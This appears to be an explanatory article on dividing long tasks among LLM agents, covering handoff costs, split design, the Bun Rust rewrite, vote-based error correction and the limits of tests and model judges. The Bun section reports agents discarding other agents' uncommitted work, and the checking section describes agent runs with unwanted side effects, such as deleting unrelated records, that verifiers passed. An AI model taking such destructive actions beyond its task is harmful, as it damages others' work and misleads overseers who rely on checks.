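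The same mistake is possible if accuracy falls at first and then levels off. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, a fresh agent that does one step avoids a context penalty of at most 0.163, but the handoff adds a penalty of 0.204, so one-step agents never beat a single agent doing the whole job. Agents that do two steps each avoid the context penalty twice per handoff, and they beat the single agent on every job of 28 steps or more. Splitting helps when the penalty a fresh agent avoids over its whole piece is larger than the penalty the handoff adds.

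Even with the best split in the table, the agent fails 84% of the time. Splitting restores the accuracy an agent has with a short context, but the chance of an error still grows with the length of the task. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) in which investors' transactions were buried in long price tables. A split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, but GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because GPT-4o couldn't do the pieces reliably either.

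### Testing the prediction

To test whether accuracy falls as context grows, Anchan and Sen first gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the same 100 arithmetic problems at five context lengths. They ran each problem twice at each length and filled the extra space with irrelevant prose. The share of wrong numbers hardly changed, from 5.5% in the shortest context to 6.0% in the longest, which was about 63,000 tokens. But the share of responses missing the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%, or 51 responses, of which 47 still had the correct number.

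Whether a long context hurts can therefore depend on what counts as failure. A company whose software reads the answer line would see a steep decline where a person reading the responses would see almost none. Repeating the instruction next to each question might solve the problem more easily than splitting the task, although Anchan and Sen didn't try it.

They then built a real version of the ledger task for the same model. Some transactions, such as the release of a hold placed three to twelve steps earlier, referred to an earlier transaction only by its number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the split system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a handoff note with the balance, the open holds and the amounts of the last twelve transactions.

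The single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7% when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens to 71% when it held more than 36,000. The rise was far steeper than in the padding test, probably because every step in this experiment depended on the earlier text. It combines the effect of length with the effect of earlier errors that Sinha and colleagues described, and the experiment can't separate the two.

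Anchan and Sen measured the handoff penalty by stopping the agent after 12 transactions on each of 100 other ledgers. They then ran the next five transactions twice, once in the same conversation and once with a fresh agent and a note. The continuing agent got 5.2% of the steps wrong and the fresh agent 2.0%, so handing off with a note was already the better choice after 12 transactions. After accounting for the fresh agent's shorter context, they estimated a penalty of 0.036 per handoff.

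From these measurements, they predicted that splitting would start to perform better at 10 transactions. They compared the systems on 100 ledgers at each of three greater lengths.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split system, predicted | Split system, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

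These rates leave out percentage fees, because an agent with a wrong balance gets every later fee wrong even if it calculates correctly. They also require every note to carry the balance forward unchanged. When Anchan and Sen checked only the final balance, the split system still did better, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4% and 10% to 0%.

The split system did better at all three lengths, and every prediction was within nine percentage points. This is good evidence that the two costs matter on this task. The evidence for the crossover is weaker, because Anchan and Sen tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions. Their uncertainty range for the crossover runs from 6 to 27, which includes the shortest ledgers they tested. The range for the handoff cost includes zero. They also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs had finished, so the close agreement with the predictions is less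 impressive.

The comparison also didn't give the two systems quite equal computing budgets. Each step had the same limit, but notes didn't count towards it, and the split system generated twice as many tokens on 20-transaction ledgers. At 100 transactions, the two systems generated almost the same number, but the single agent read about two million tokens per ledger, compared with 200,000 for the split system, because it reread its whole history at every step. Splitting a long task may be worthwhile for the saving in computation alone.

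The experiment used one model, set to reason only briefly, on one artificial task. An ordinary program could reconcile these ledgers perfectly, and the crossover might come much later for a stronger model.

### Evidence from other tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, keeping the tools, prompts and computing resources the same. It covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from three families. Compared with the single agent, the teams' results ranged from an 80.8% improvement on financial reasoning that divides naturally into parts to a 70.0% loss on planning in which each step follows from the last. These are relative changes, so if a single agent succeeded 50% of the time, a team that did 70% worse would succeed 15% of the time.

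Teams did worse on sequential planning, so a long chain of steps isn't enough to justify a team, although Tang and colleagues' theorem might suggest otherwise. When each step depends on many details of the earlier ones, handoffs can hurt performance badly, and splitting the task then helps only if keeping it in one long context would hurt more. How the pieces depend on each other therefore matters as much as the length of the task.

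Kim, Gu and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict which arrangement would perform best from the features of the task, the team and the underlying model. It explained about 37% of the variation in performance on results not used to fit it, or 41% with a different measure of the models' ability. Such a prediction can help a company decide what to try first, but most of the variation remains unexplained, so the company should still test a design before choosing it.

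The answer can also change when the company upgrades its model. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) compared teams with a single agent on tasks that required agents to share different amounts of information. On ALFWorld's household chores, which required almost no sharing, the team's lead shrank from 19.4 percentage points with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 2.3 with the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. On one measure of travel planning, which required more sharing, the team went from 1.7 points ahead to 23.3 points behind. We would expect this pattern if stronger models handle long contexts better, since they would gain less from a fresh start but still lose information at each handoff. The results don't establish that as the cause, because the models differ in many other ways.

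### Measuring both costs on a real job

A company can copy the design of the ledger experiment without using any of its numbers. Suppose it wants an agent to reconcile accounts with 40 transactions, where each result depends on the running balance. It could do the following:

1. Run the whole job with one agent on several sets of past accounts. Record which steps went wrong and how much text was in the context at each one. A step that correctly processes a wrong balance shouldn't count as a new error.
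2. Stop some runs partway through and do the next few steps twice, once in the same context and once in a fresh one with a handoff note.
3. If the fresh start does better, run the complete job both ways at its real length, on the same accounts.

Suppose the single agent has a 1% chance of failing at each of the first ten steps, 2% at each of the next ten, 4% at each of the third ten and 7% at each of the last ten. If errors are independent, it gets the whole job right about 24% of the time. If a fresh agent takes over after every ten steps and the later agents have a 1.5% chance of failing at each step, including errors caused by the handoff notes, the chance of success rises to about 57%. If poor notes raised the later agents' failure rate to 5% per step, the chance of success would fall to about 19%, and the company would do better to keep the single agent.

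If the error rate stays flat throughout the task, the company can stop after the first measurement. The growing context isn't adding errors, so the company should focus on making the individual steps more reliable. If the rate rises, the company still may not need multiple agents. In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent that writes a note, clears its context and carries on is equivalent to a split system, because the benefit comes from the fresh context. A harness that can reset one agent may be simpler to run than one that coordinates several.

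## Choosing where to cut and what to pass on

If the company finds that its agent makes fewer errors after a fresh start, it still has to decide where one agent should stop and the next begin, and what the next one needs to know. The answers depend on whether the company wants shorter contexts or more familiar work for each agent, because a split can achieve one without the other.

Most research on splitting tasks concerns short contexts. In the ledger experiment by Anchan and Sen, each agent did the same kind of work as before but less of it, and splitting helped once the errors it avoided outweighed the drawbacks of the handoffs. Splitting can also make the work more familiar to the model. A model may never have practised preparing a claim against a supplier, but it has probably practised searching documents, writing database queries and doing arithmetic, so the company might divide the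 work on the claim into those tasks.

Splitting a task into pieces that resemble the model's training plausibly helps, because success rates differ so much between kinds of work. But the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for keeping contexts short. None of the studies of splitting below tested it directly, by keeping context length the same and changing only how closely the pieces resemble the model's training.

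An agent may be familiar with every piece of a job but not with planning the pieces or combining their results. The model that had learned every invented string function, for example, still rarely managed a chain of three until it practised combining them. Suppose an agent does each of five pieces correctly 98% of the time, makes a sound plan 60% of the time and combines correct results properly 80% of the time. If these are independent, its chance of completing the job is 0.98⁵ × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%. Perfecting all five pieces would raise this only to 48%, while having a person write a sound plan would raise it to 72%. The company can find the weak part by giving the agent a correct plan in some runs and a full set of correct results to combine in others.

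### Finding where a job comes apart

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, propose a way to decide where to cut. They draw a completed run as a graph with one node for each step, and add an edge from an earlier step to a later one that depends on it. Step *t* depends on step *i* if

*Q*(*aₜ* | history without step *i*) < *Q*(*aₜ* | full history) − *δ*

where *aₜ* is the agent's action at step *t*, *Q* is how well that action can be expected to turn out, and *δ* is a threshold. In other words, removing the record of step *i* would make the later action noticeably worse.

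A bridge edge is one whose removal would separate the graph into two unconnected parts. The claim against the supplier gives a small example.

| Step | Work | Uses the results of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the supplier's invoices | None |
| 2 | Match payments to the invoices | 1 |
| 3 | Calculate what the company still owes | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Find the delivery records | None |
| 5 | Compare them with the contract's deadlines | 4 |
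| 6 | Calculate compensation for late deliveries | 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Write the letter | 3 and 6 |

The edges from step 3 to step 7 and from step 6 to step 7 are bridges. Cutting both leaves three pieces: the debt, the compensation and the letter. The edge from step 1 to step 2 isn't a bridge, because those steps are also connected through step 3.

If every step adds one unit of text to the context, a single agent reads 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 units of earlier work. With three agents, the first two read three units each and the letter writer reads only the two final results, for a total of eight. Yuan, Wu and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge never increases this total, provided the whole graph is known and nobody condenses the context.

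Suppose the contract sets compensation as a percentage of the invoice, so that step 6 also needs step 1. The graph then has no bridges, because two routes connect the debt and the compensation. Under a strict reading of the rule, one agent should do the whole job. That seems too cautious, since the invoice amounts would fit in a short note. The definition doesn't account for how much information has to cross a connection, and a single bridge could carry an entire code base.

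Nobody has the graph until the job is finished, so the researchers' method, SAIGE, has agents guess the bridges during the run. When an agent expects that only one later step will use its current result, and that nothing else connects the two parts of the job, it gives the later part to a new agent and waits. If the new agent fails, the original agent records what went wrong and tries again.

### When splitting helped on four benchmarks

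Yuan, Wu and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and three other multi-agent methods on four benchmarks, all in the same harness. Terminal Bench 2.1 has command-line tasks. In NL2Repo, agents write a complete code library from a written description, and in Deep Research Bench II they write research reports. AgentIF-OneDay has everyday requests that often involve files. All scores are out of 100.

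| Benchmark | Model | One agent | Three other methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
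| Deep Research Bench II | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

On the two programming benchmarks, the three other methods always did worse than one agent, and SAIGE did about as well as one agent. On everyday requests, SAIGE beat the single agent by 18 points with DeepSeek's model and 12 with OpenAI's. Yuan, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the work. In programming, later steps often depend on files and settings from much earlier ones, so there are few bridges. Research and everyday requests are easier to split into separate parts.

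They reached this explanation after seeing the scores, and illustrate it with the dependencies in one run of each kind. It would be more convincing if they had counted the bridges beforehand and predicted which jobs would benefit. Generating more tokens may also explain some of the improvement. On Deep Research Bench II, with DeepSeek's model, SAIGE generated 20 million tokens and the single agent generated 7 million. This is a weaker explanation for the improvement on AgentIF-OneDay, where SAIGE generated 3 million tokens, the single agent generated 2 million, and SAIGE read slightly less.

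More agents did not reliably help. With DeepSeek's model on AgentIF-OneDay, SAIGE scored 62.5 with at most two agents, 71.8 with at most four and 64.0 with at most six. The theory predicts a peak at about four agents, because the average task had 2.82 bridges and cutting every bridge leaves one more piece than there were bridges. Letting agents create their own agents, which could then create others, lowered the four-agent score to 63.2.

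Wrongly predicting a bridge also seemed to matter more than missing one. Across runs, the score per token correlated more strongly with the share of predicted bridges that were real than with the share of real bridges that the method found. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company unsure about a cut should leave the pieces together.

### Automatic and expert splits

Some frameworks design the whole team of agents automatically. ADAS, for example, has a model write code for new arrangements of agents and records how well each one works. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six such frameworks on mathematics, science questions, programming and web research. For comparison, they asked a single model each question five times and took the most common answer.

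This simple method usually scored higher, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was difficult mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where some of the automatic teams did much better. When the researchers examined the teams' designs, they found agents with different roles doing much the same work, and many designs amounted to asking one model the same question several times.

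Jwalapuram and colleagues built a benchmark that should suit teams, since the previous ones might not have. In each of its 588 test problems, investors' transactions are hidden among 30 days of share prices, and the task is to find who could have been first, or last, to reach a certain profit or loss. The automatic teams still did worse than one model asked repeatedly, but a split the researchers designed themselves raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

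Suppose a problem asks which of two investors could first have sold at a 10% profit. The expert split handles it like this:

1. One agent turns the question into a fixed form that lists the investors, the target and the rule for choosing the winner.
2. For each investor, another agent extracts the purchase price, say $50, and the later prices of that share.
3. A third kind of agent, which sees only this extract, calculates a target price of $55 and finds the first day on which the share reached it.
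4. An ordinary Python program runs the two investors' calculations in parallel, compares the dates and picks the winner.

This gives each agent both a short context and a familiar kind of work, so we can't tell from the result which of the two helped. It also relieves the model of most of the planning and combining, because experts chose the steps in advance and a program compares the dates, which rules out reasoning errors in the comparison. The experts could use one plan for every problem because a single generator had produced all the problems. The result is therefore good evidence for expert planning on repeated jobs, but weaker evidence for jobs that nobody has done before.

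The experts' advantage over automatic methods may also have shrunk since Jwalapuram and colleagues' study, which used older models, including GPT-4o. SAIGE, which used newer models and chose its own cuts, improved results on two of its four benchmarks. No one has compared SAIGE with an expert split on the same tasks.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, applied an expert split to less uniform work. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten Linux utilities in C, using only the published documentation as a specification. The first stage turned each manual into a checklist of behaviours, with tests for each item. The second produced a design and listed every point on which the manual was unclear, so that a person could decide what the program should do. Agents then wrote the code one checklist item at a time, often with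 a fresh agent for each item. The agents had to keep working until the complete set of tests passed, which guards against new code breaking existing code.

When the researchers fed the programs random input, the new versions were typically as reliable as the established human-written ones, and often more so. The new versions had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang. Splitting the job this way produces small coding tasks with tests, which is probably the kind of work the model does best. But the study didn't test a single agent writing the same utilities without the split, so we can't tell how much the split contributed. The model may also have learned from the original utilities' source code during training.

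### What the next agent needs to know

The harness in *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides a request into at most six subtasks, each of which passes on only its answer and the names of any files it produced. Later agents don't receive the searches, failed commands or reasoning behind that answer. The harness also keeps the original request as the overall goal, because an agent given only its own subtask may miss a requirement that applies to the whole job, such as the format of the final document.

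A handoff should also report failure. In one task, a user wanted a slide presentation revised with material from Wikipedia and a new image. One subtask collected the material, but the next failed with a file error. The harness reported the unfinished subtask instead of treating the job as complete. A final check then found the presentation was missing, and a repair step produced it.

Splitting the request raised the average score on AgentIF-OneDay from 0.771 to 0.804. A final check against the original request, without splitting, did the same, and using both raised it to 0.821. The check added about two minutes to an average run of 28 minutes, while splitting added more than ten. A company worried mainly about forgotten requirements might therefore try adding a final check before it tries splitting. Every version tested kept the system for passing on results, so the figures don't show which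 parts of a handoff matter.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the instructions for each piece. It compares two ways of using the same skills, which are packages of instructions and other files for particular kinds of task. An agent can load a skill's instructions into its own context and follow them, or pass them to a subagent that starts with a fresh context and returns only its result.

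For every model tested, loading the instructions from packages that people had written for the benchmark worked at least as well as using a subagent. Most of those packages contained useful knowledge but didn't specify what the subagent would receive or what it should return. The researchers then created packages that stated the inputs, the procedure and the outputs. With these, using a subagent worked better than loading the instructions, and the advantage was largest for the smaller models.

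Clear inputs and outputs may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the new packages were made from successful runs on the same benchmark and so also contained procedures that had already worked. The results cover only the 64 of 87 tasks for which packages could be made. Still, the comparison suggests a likely reason why subagents fail. The main agent has to choose the right subagent and give it enough information, and it can hardly do so if nobody has written down what the subagent needs.

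You can't always predict what a later piece will need, so SAIGE lets agents look up earlier results when they need them instead of putting everything in the first message. Without this feature, its score on AgentIF-OneDay fell from 71.8 to 66.2.

For the claim against the supplier, the agent that calculates the compensation could pass on the following:

- the manager's original request, including an instruction that the letter should not threaten legal action
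- the result, say $4,200 for three late deliveries, and the file that contains the calculation
- any decision that the letter must respect, such as using the deadlines in the contract and not the later ones in emails
- anything unresolved, such as a fourth delivery left out of the total because its record has no date
- the location of the delivery records, in case the letter writer needs to check one

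An agent handing off work can leave out most of its searches and false starts, but not a failed attempt that the next agent would otherwise be likely to repeat.

### Rewriting Bun in another language

A much larger project combined most of these methods. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. The original had 535,496 lines, and he estimated a rewrite would take a small team a year. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), agents did it in 11 days in May, using about 50 automated workflows and, for much of the work, an early version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

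Sumner began with the decisions that every piece would share. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Agents then examined how long each part of the program's data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table. Sumner reviewed both documents and tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

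The work was split mainly by file. One agent translated a file, two others looked for errors, and another corrected them. Eventually, four groups of 16 agents worked in parallel, each group in its own copy of the code. In later workflows, agents fixed compiler errors, got Bun's individual commands to run, and worked through the failing tests.

Files in a large program depend heavily on each other, so splitting the work by file cuts across many dependencies. The split could work here because the agents didn't have to wait for each other's translations. Each could read the original Zig file, and the guide and the table had already settled much of what the translations had to agree on. Other tightly connected work may also become easier to divide once someone has made the shared decisions and written them down.

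Sumner checked the translation in three ways. The reviewing agents saw only the code changes, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found that a translated function would release the same memory twice, although the code compiled and looked plausible. The Rust compiler caught other mistakes. Bun's tests, which contain about a million separate checks, still applied because they were written in TypeScript rather than Zig.

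About two minutes after the full translation began, agents sharing one copy of the code started running commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner banned those commands, along with the slow tool that compiles Rust code.

Because of the ban on compiling, none of the translation worked at first, even though two reviewers had checked every line. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and agents then needed about 12 hours to fix roughly 1,600 compiler errors. Some of the trouble came from splitting the new version into dozens of separately compiled packages. The split saved time, but Rust doesn't allow such packages to depend on each other in a circle. In a post during the project, Sumner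 (2026) called layering the packages one of the tricky parts of the port.

Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program in July and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Wide use doesn't show that it has fewer faults than the old version. Anthropic also reports that its developers moved ten code packages to new languages in a month, but it sells the tools they used. Bun was an unusually favourable case because the old program specified what almost every piece should do and the tests could check the whole program. A team designing a new product would have no old program to follow and might have few tests.

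### Signs of a bad cut

Earlier research on why teams of agents fail, including a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, mostly covered problems that arise during a run, such as lapses in communication. Some of these problems start with how the job is divided, and a company can look for them in a few trial runs before it divides a whole job.

Lost constraints are the easiest to overlook, because each agent may follow its own instructions perfectly. Yuan, Wu and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to build a version of the game *Doom* for a simulated processor. The correct build settings depended on how the simulator arranged its memory, but the split left out that connection. The building agent kept changing settings that weren't causing the problem, while the testing agent kept asking for another build. To catch this, the company can list every requirement in the original request,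 check which pieces could break each one, and tell the agents working on those pieces about it.

Duplicated work adds to the bill. On Terminal Bench with DeepSeek's model, one of the multi-agent methods read 621 million tokens, compared with 475 million for the single agent, and scored nine points lower. Some repetition is unavoidable because a new agent has to read information that another already has. But if several agents search the same records or repeat the same calculation, the company should combine their parts of the task or have one agent do the shared work first.

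Pieces may also pass their own checks and then fail together, as Bun's translated files did. Sumner could still fix the errors at that late stage because the compiler listed them, but most office work has no comparable check. If one agent calculates the supplier's debt before tax and another calculates the compensation after tax, both calculations may be correct, but subtracting one from the other in the letter will give the wrong amount. The company should therefore take one small claim all the way to the finished letter before it runs a hundred claims through the first piece.

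If two agents keep waiting for each other, or keep sending the same result back for changes, their work may be too closely connected to split at that point. Longer notes between them can help if they are missing a fixed fact, such as whether amounts include tax. If each agent's decisions keep changing what the other should do, it is usually better to give both pieces to one agent.

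## Checking each piece of a split task

A company that splits a job can check each result before the next agent uses it, and correct any error before later steps build on it. A small result is also usually easier to check than a large one. A bookkeeper can compare one transaction with a bank statement in seconds, but can't tell from a wrong closing balance which of 40 transactions caused it.

Suppose an agent gets each of those 40 transactions wrong 2% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then reaches the correct balance 45% of the time. If the company checks only the final balance and starts again whenever it is wrong, the agent processes about 90 transactions on average for each correct set of accounts. If the company instead checks each transaction perfectly as soon as it is processed, and the agent repeats only the ones that fail, the average is about 41.

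Real checks miss some errors. Anchan and Sen give a formula for a step with one retry:

failure rate after checking = *e*(1 − *q*) + *eqr*

where *e* is the failure rate of the first attempt, *q* is the share of failures that the check catches, and *r* is the failure rate of the retry. If the check catches 90% of failures and a retry is as good as a first attempt, the failure rate per transaction drops from 2% to about 0.24%. The chance of correct accounts rises from 45% to 91%. The formula assumes that the check never spoils a correct answer, which isn't always true.

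### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this idea to an extreme. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, and failed almost completely with more.

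MAKER handles each move like this:

1. An agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone.
2. The agent returns one move and the resulting position in a fixed format.
3. The system discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and asks again.
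4. It collects answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the position match exactly.
5. It passes the winning move and position to a new agent, which makes the next move.

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a random sample of steps to estimate their error rates and costs. Of the commercial models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1 nano was the cheapest per token, but GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, had by far the lowest expected cost for the whole puzzle. It got about one step in a thousand wrong when its answers were of normal length. The open model gpt-oss-20b would have been cheaper, but the researchers found OpenAI's service more reliable.

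Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini and a required lead of three votes, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct. The run needed at least 3.1 million answers. The shortest answer in the first round of voting was 256 tokens long, so the total output was probably more than 800 million tokens. They estimate that choosing this model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory built MAKER, reports that small models gave the most reliability per dollar.

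### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, there is only one possible wrong answer, and errors are independent. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as probable as the swapped version. Since this is true of every such sequence, it is also the ratio between the chance of a right result and the chance of a wrong one. Therefore

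chance that the vote is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

A run succeeds only if every vote is right, so we calculate its chance of success by raising the probability that one vote is right to the power of the number of steps. The table uses *p* = 0.99 and a million steps.

| Lead required (*k*) | Average answers per step | Chance that one vote is wrong | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
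| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about one extra answer per step and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. Each extra vote in the lead lets the system complete about 99 times as many steps with the same reliability. An agent that is right only 90% of the time would still have a 98% chance of completing a million steps correctly with a lead of eight, which takes about ten answers per step. But if the wrong answer is more probable than the right one, requiring a larger lead makes the result worse.

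Voting is also a reason to keep the pieces small. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent gets a piece of 1,000 steps right only about once in 23,000 attempts. Since MAKER needs several right answers that match exactly, voting on pieces that long would take an impractical number of attempts.

### What the result depends on

The researchers supplied the strategy, so the run tested only whether a model can follow a plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle perfectly. They chose it because it measures reliability over a great many steps. In a smaller experiment, agents voted on how to split multiplication problems into parts. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a modest step towards planning, because people have known how to split multiplication for centuries.

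The steps were also unusually uniform. The error rate hardly changed as the researchers added disks, and they knew the correct answer to every sampled step, so they could choose the lead before the full run. Average accuracy is a poor guide when some steps are much harder than others. If a single step has an accuracy of 40%, with one wrong alternative, a vote with a lead of three will be right only 23% of the time, and the whole run can't succeed more often than that, however reliable the other steps are.

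The handoffs lost nothing, because the position of 20 disks fits on a line or two. Anchan and Sen point out that complete handoffs were as necessary as the voting. If one handoff in 100,000 left out something essential, a million-step run would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts, even if every vote were correct. A handoff note about a supplier's claim can rarely be as complete as a list of disk positions.

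### When every copy makes the same mistake

The voting formula also assumes that copies of a model fail independently. An early test supported this, since GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 sampled steps twice and never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. The excess was largest when the researchers counted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and smaller when they discarded those answers.

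Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. Each agent received the disks on a peg as a list from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. One answer then wrote disk 13 at the start of the new list and another wrote it at the end, so MAKER counted them as different answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted the votes for both mistakes together. The correct answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers collected more votes.

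*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model that attempted a materials science problem four times. Each time, it divided by 1,000 to convert a unit when it should have multiplied, so a vote among the four attempts wouldn't have caught the error.

Suppose one in 200 of the company's transactions is a credit note, which the agent misreads as an invoice 80% of the time. Voting with a lead of three raises that error rate to 98.5%, and a lead of four raises it to 99.6%. If the agent is 99% accurate on everything else, it gets a whole ledger of 100 transactions right 25% of the time without voting and 61% of the time with a lead of three. A larger lead won't improve on 61%, because 39% of ledgers contain at least one credit note.

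Anchan and Sen calculate how far a majority vote can reduce the error rate when copies share failures. In their simplest model, all the copies have the same outcome with probability *ρ* and otherwise answer independently. As the number of copies grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches *ρ* times the failure rate of one answer. If one answer fails 5.5% of the time and *ρ* is 0.12, the lowest failure rate a majority vote can approach is about 0.7%.

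In this model, *ρ* is also the correlation between two copies' failures. But the same correlation could come from a few steps that nearly every copy gets wrong, and the floor would then be higher. Anchan and Sen prove that with these numbers the floor can't exceed 3.1%, whatever the pattern of failures. A 100-step job would finish without an error about half the time at the lower floor and less than 5% of the time at the upper one. The numbers are illustrative, roughly in line with Anchan and Sen's measurements of a small model on arithmetic.

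Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each copy or using different models, so that failures are less alike. The company could show one copy the original document and another a table of its contents. Neither remedy is certain to work, because different models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

### What each kind of check misses

A company can also check a piece without voting. Every kind of check can pass bad work and reject good work.

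| Check | Most useful for | Errors it can miss | Correct work it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test | Calculations and code with a known result | Faults outside the tested cases, and unwanted changes elsewhere | An unexpected format or a different valid solution |
| Rule | Impossible or malformed results | A plausible wrong answer | An unusual right answer |
| Second model | Work with no single right answer | Mistakes that both models make | Work that differs from what the model expects |
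| Person | Unclear requirements and matters of judgement | Errors in long or persuasive work | A sound but unfamiliar method |

Exact tests can pass faulty work and fail correct work. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) reports that the official verifier of KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, missed 16.9% of demonstrated faults. It also describes an audit of five benchmarks in which agents use websites and other software. Of 150 sampled runs that the verifiers had marked as failures, 15.3% should have passed. The audit didn't examine runs that had passed, so we can't calculate the verifiers' overall accuracy from it.

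Unwanted changes are easy to miss because tests usually check only the requested result. According to one bug report, a WorkArena verifier for deleting a record would also accept a run that deleted unrelated records. An accounting test could have the same weakness if it checked the new transaction but not the old ones. Comparing all the records before and after the step would reveal any unwanted changes to them.

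Rules take little compute and can catch errors that several copies share. At step 10,241, a program that checked whether a move was legal would have rejected the published wrong answers, because disk 13 can't go on top of disk 2. It would have accepted a legal move in the wrong direction, though. Rules can also reject a lot of correct work. About 90% of the answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were still right, so MAKER's length limit discarded around nine right answers for every wrong one. This hardly mattered because long answers were rare and a replacement took one short call, but it would matter for a piece that takes an agent all day.

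A second model can judge a letter or a summary, for which no exact test exists, but it may not notice what else the agent did. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites a test on 232 runs with bad side effects. The best judge of side effects, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, correctly identified them in only 24.1% of the runs. Side effects are probably a hard case, so we shouldn't assume that models catch so few errors in general.

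A second model also helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a reviewer would normally catch 90% of errors, but misses half of those because it makes the same mistake as the agent. It then catches 45%, and the chance that the accounts are correct in the 40-transaction example falls from 91% to 64%. Anchan and Sen call it plausible that a reviewer with a fresh context shares fewer mistakes with the agent than the agent does when rereading its own work, but they haven't tested this. It still takes little effort to give the reviewer the source documents and leave out the agent's reasoning, as Sumner did with Bun.

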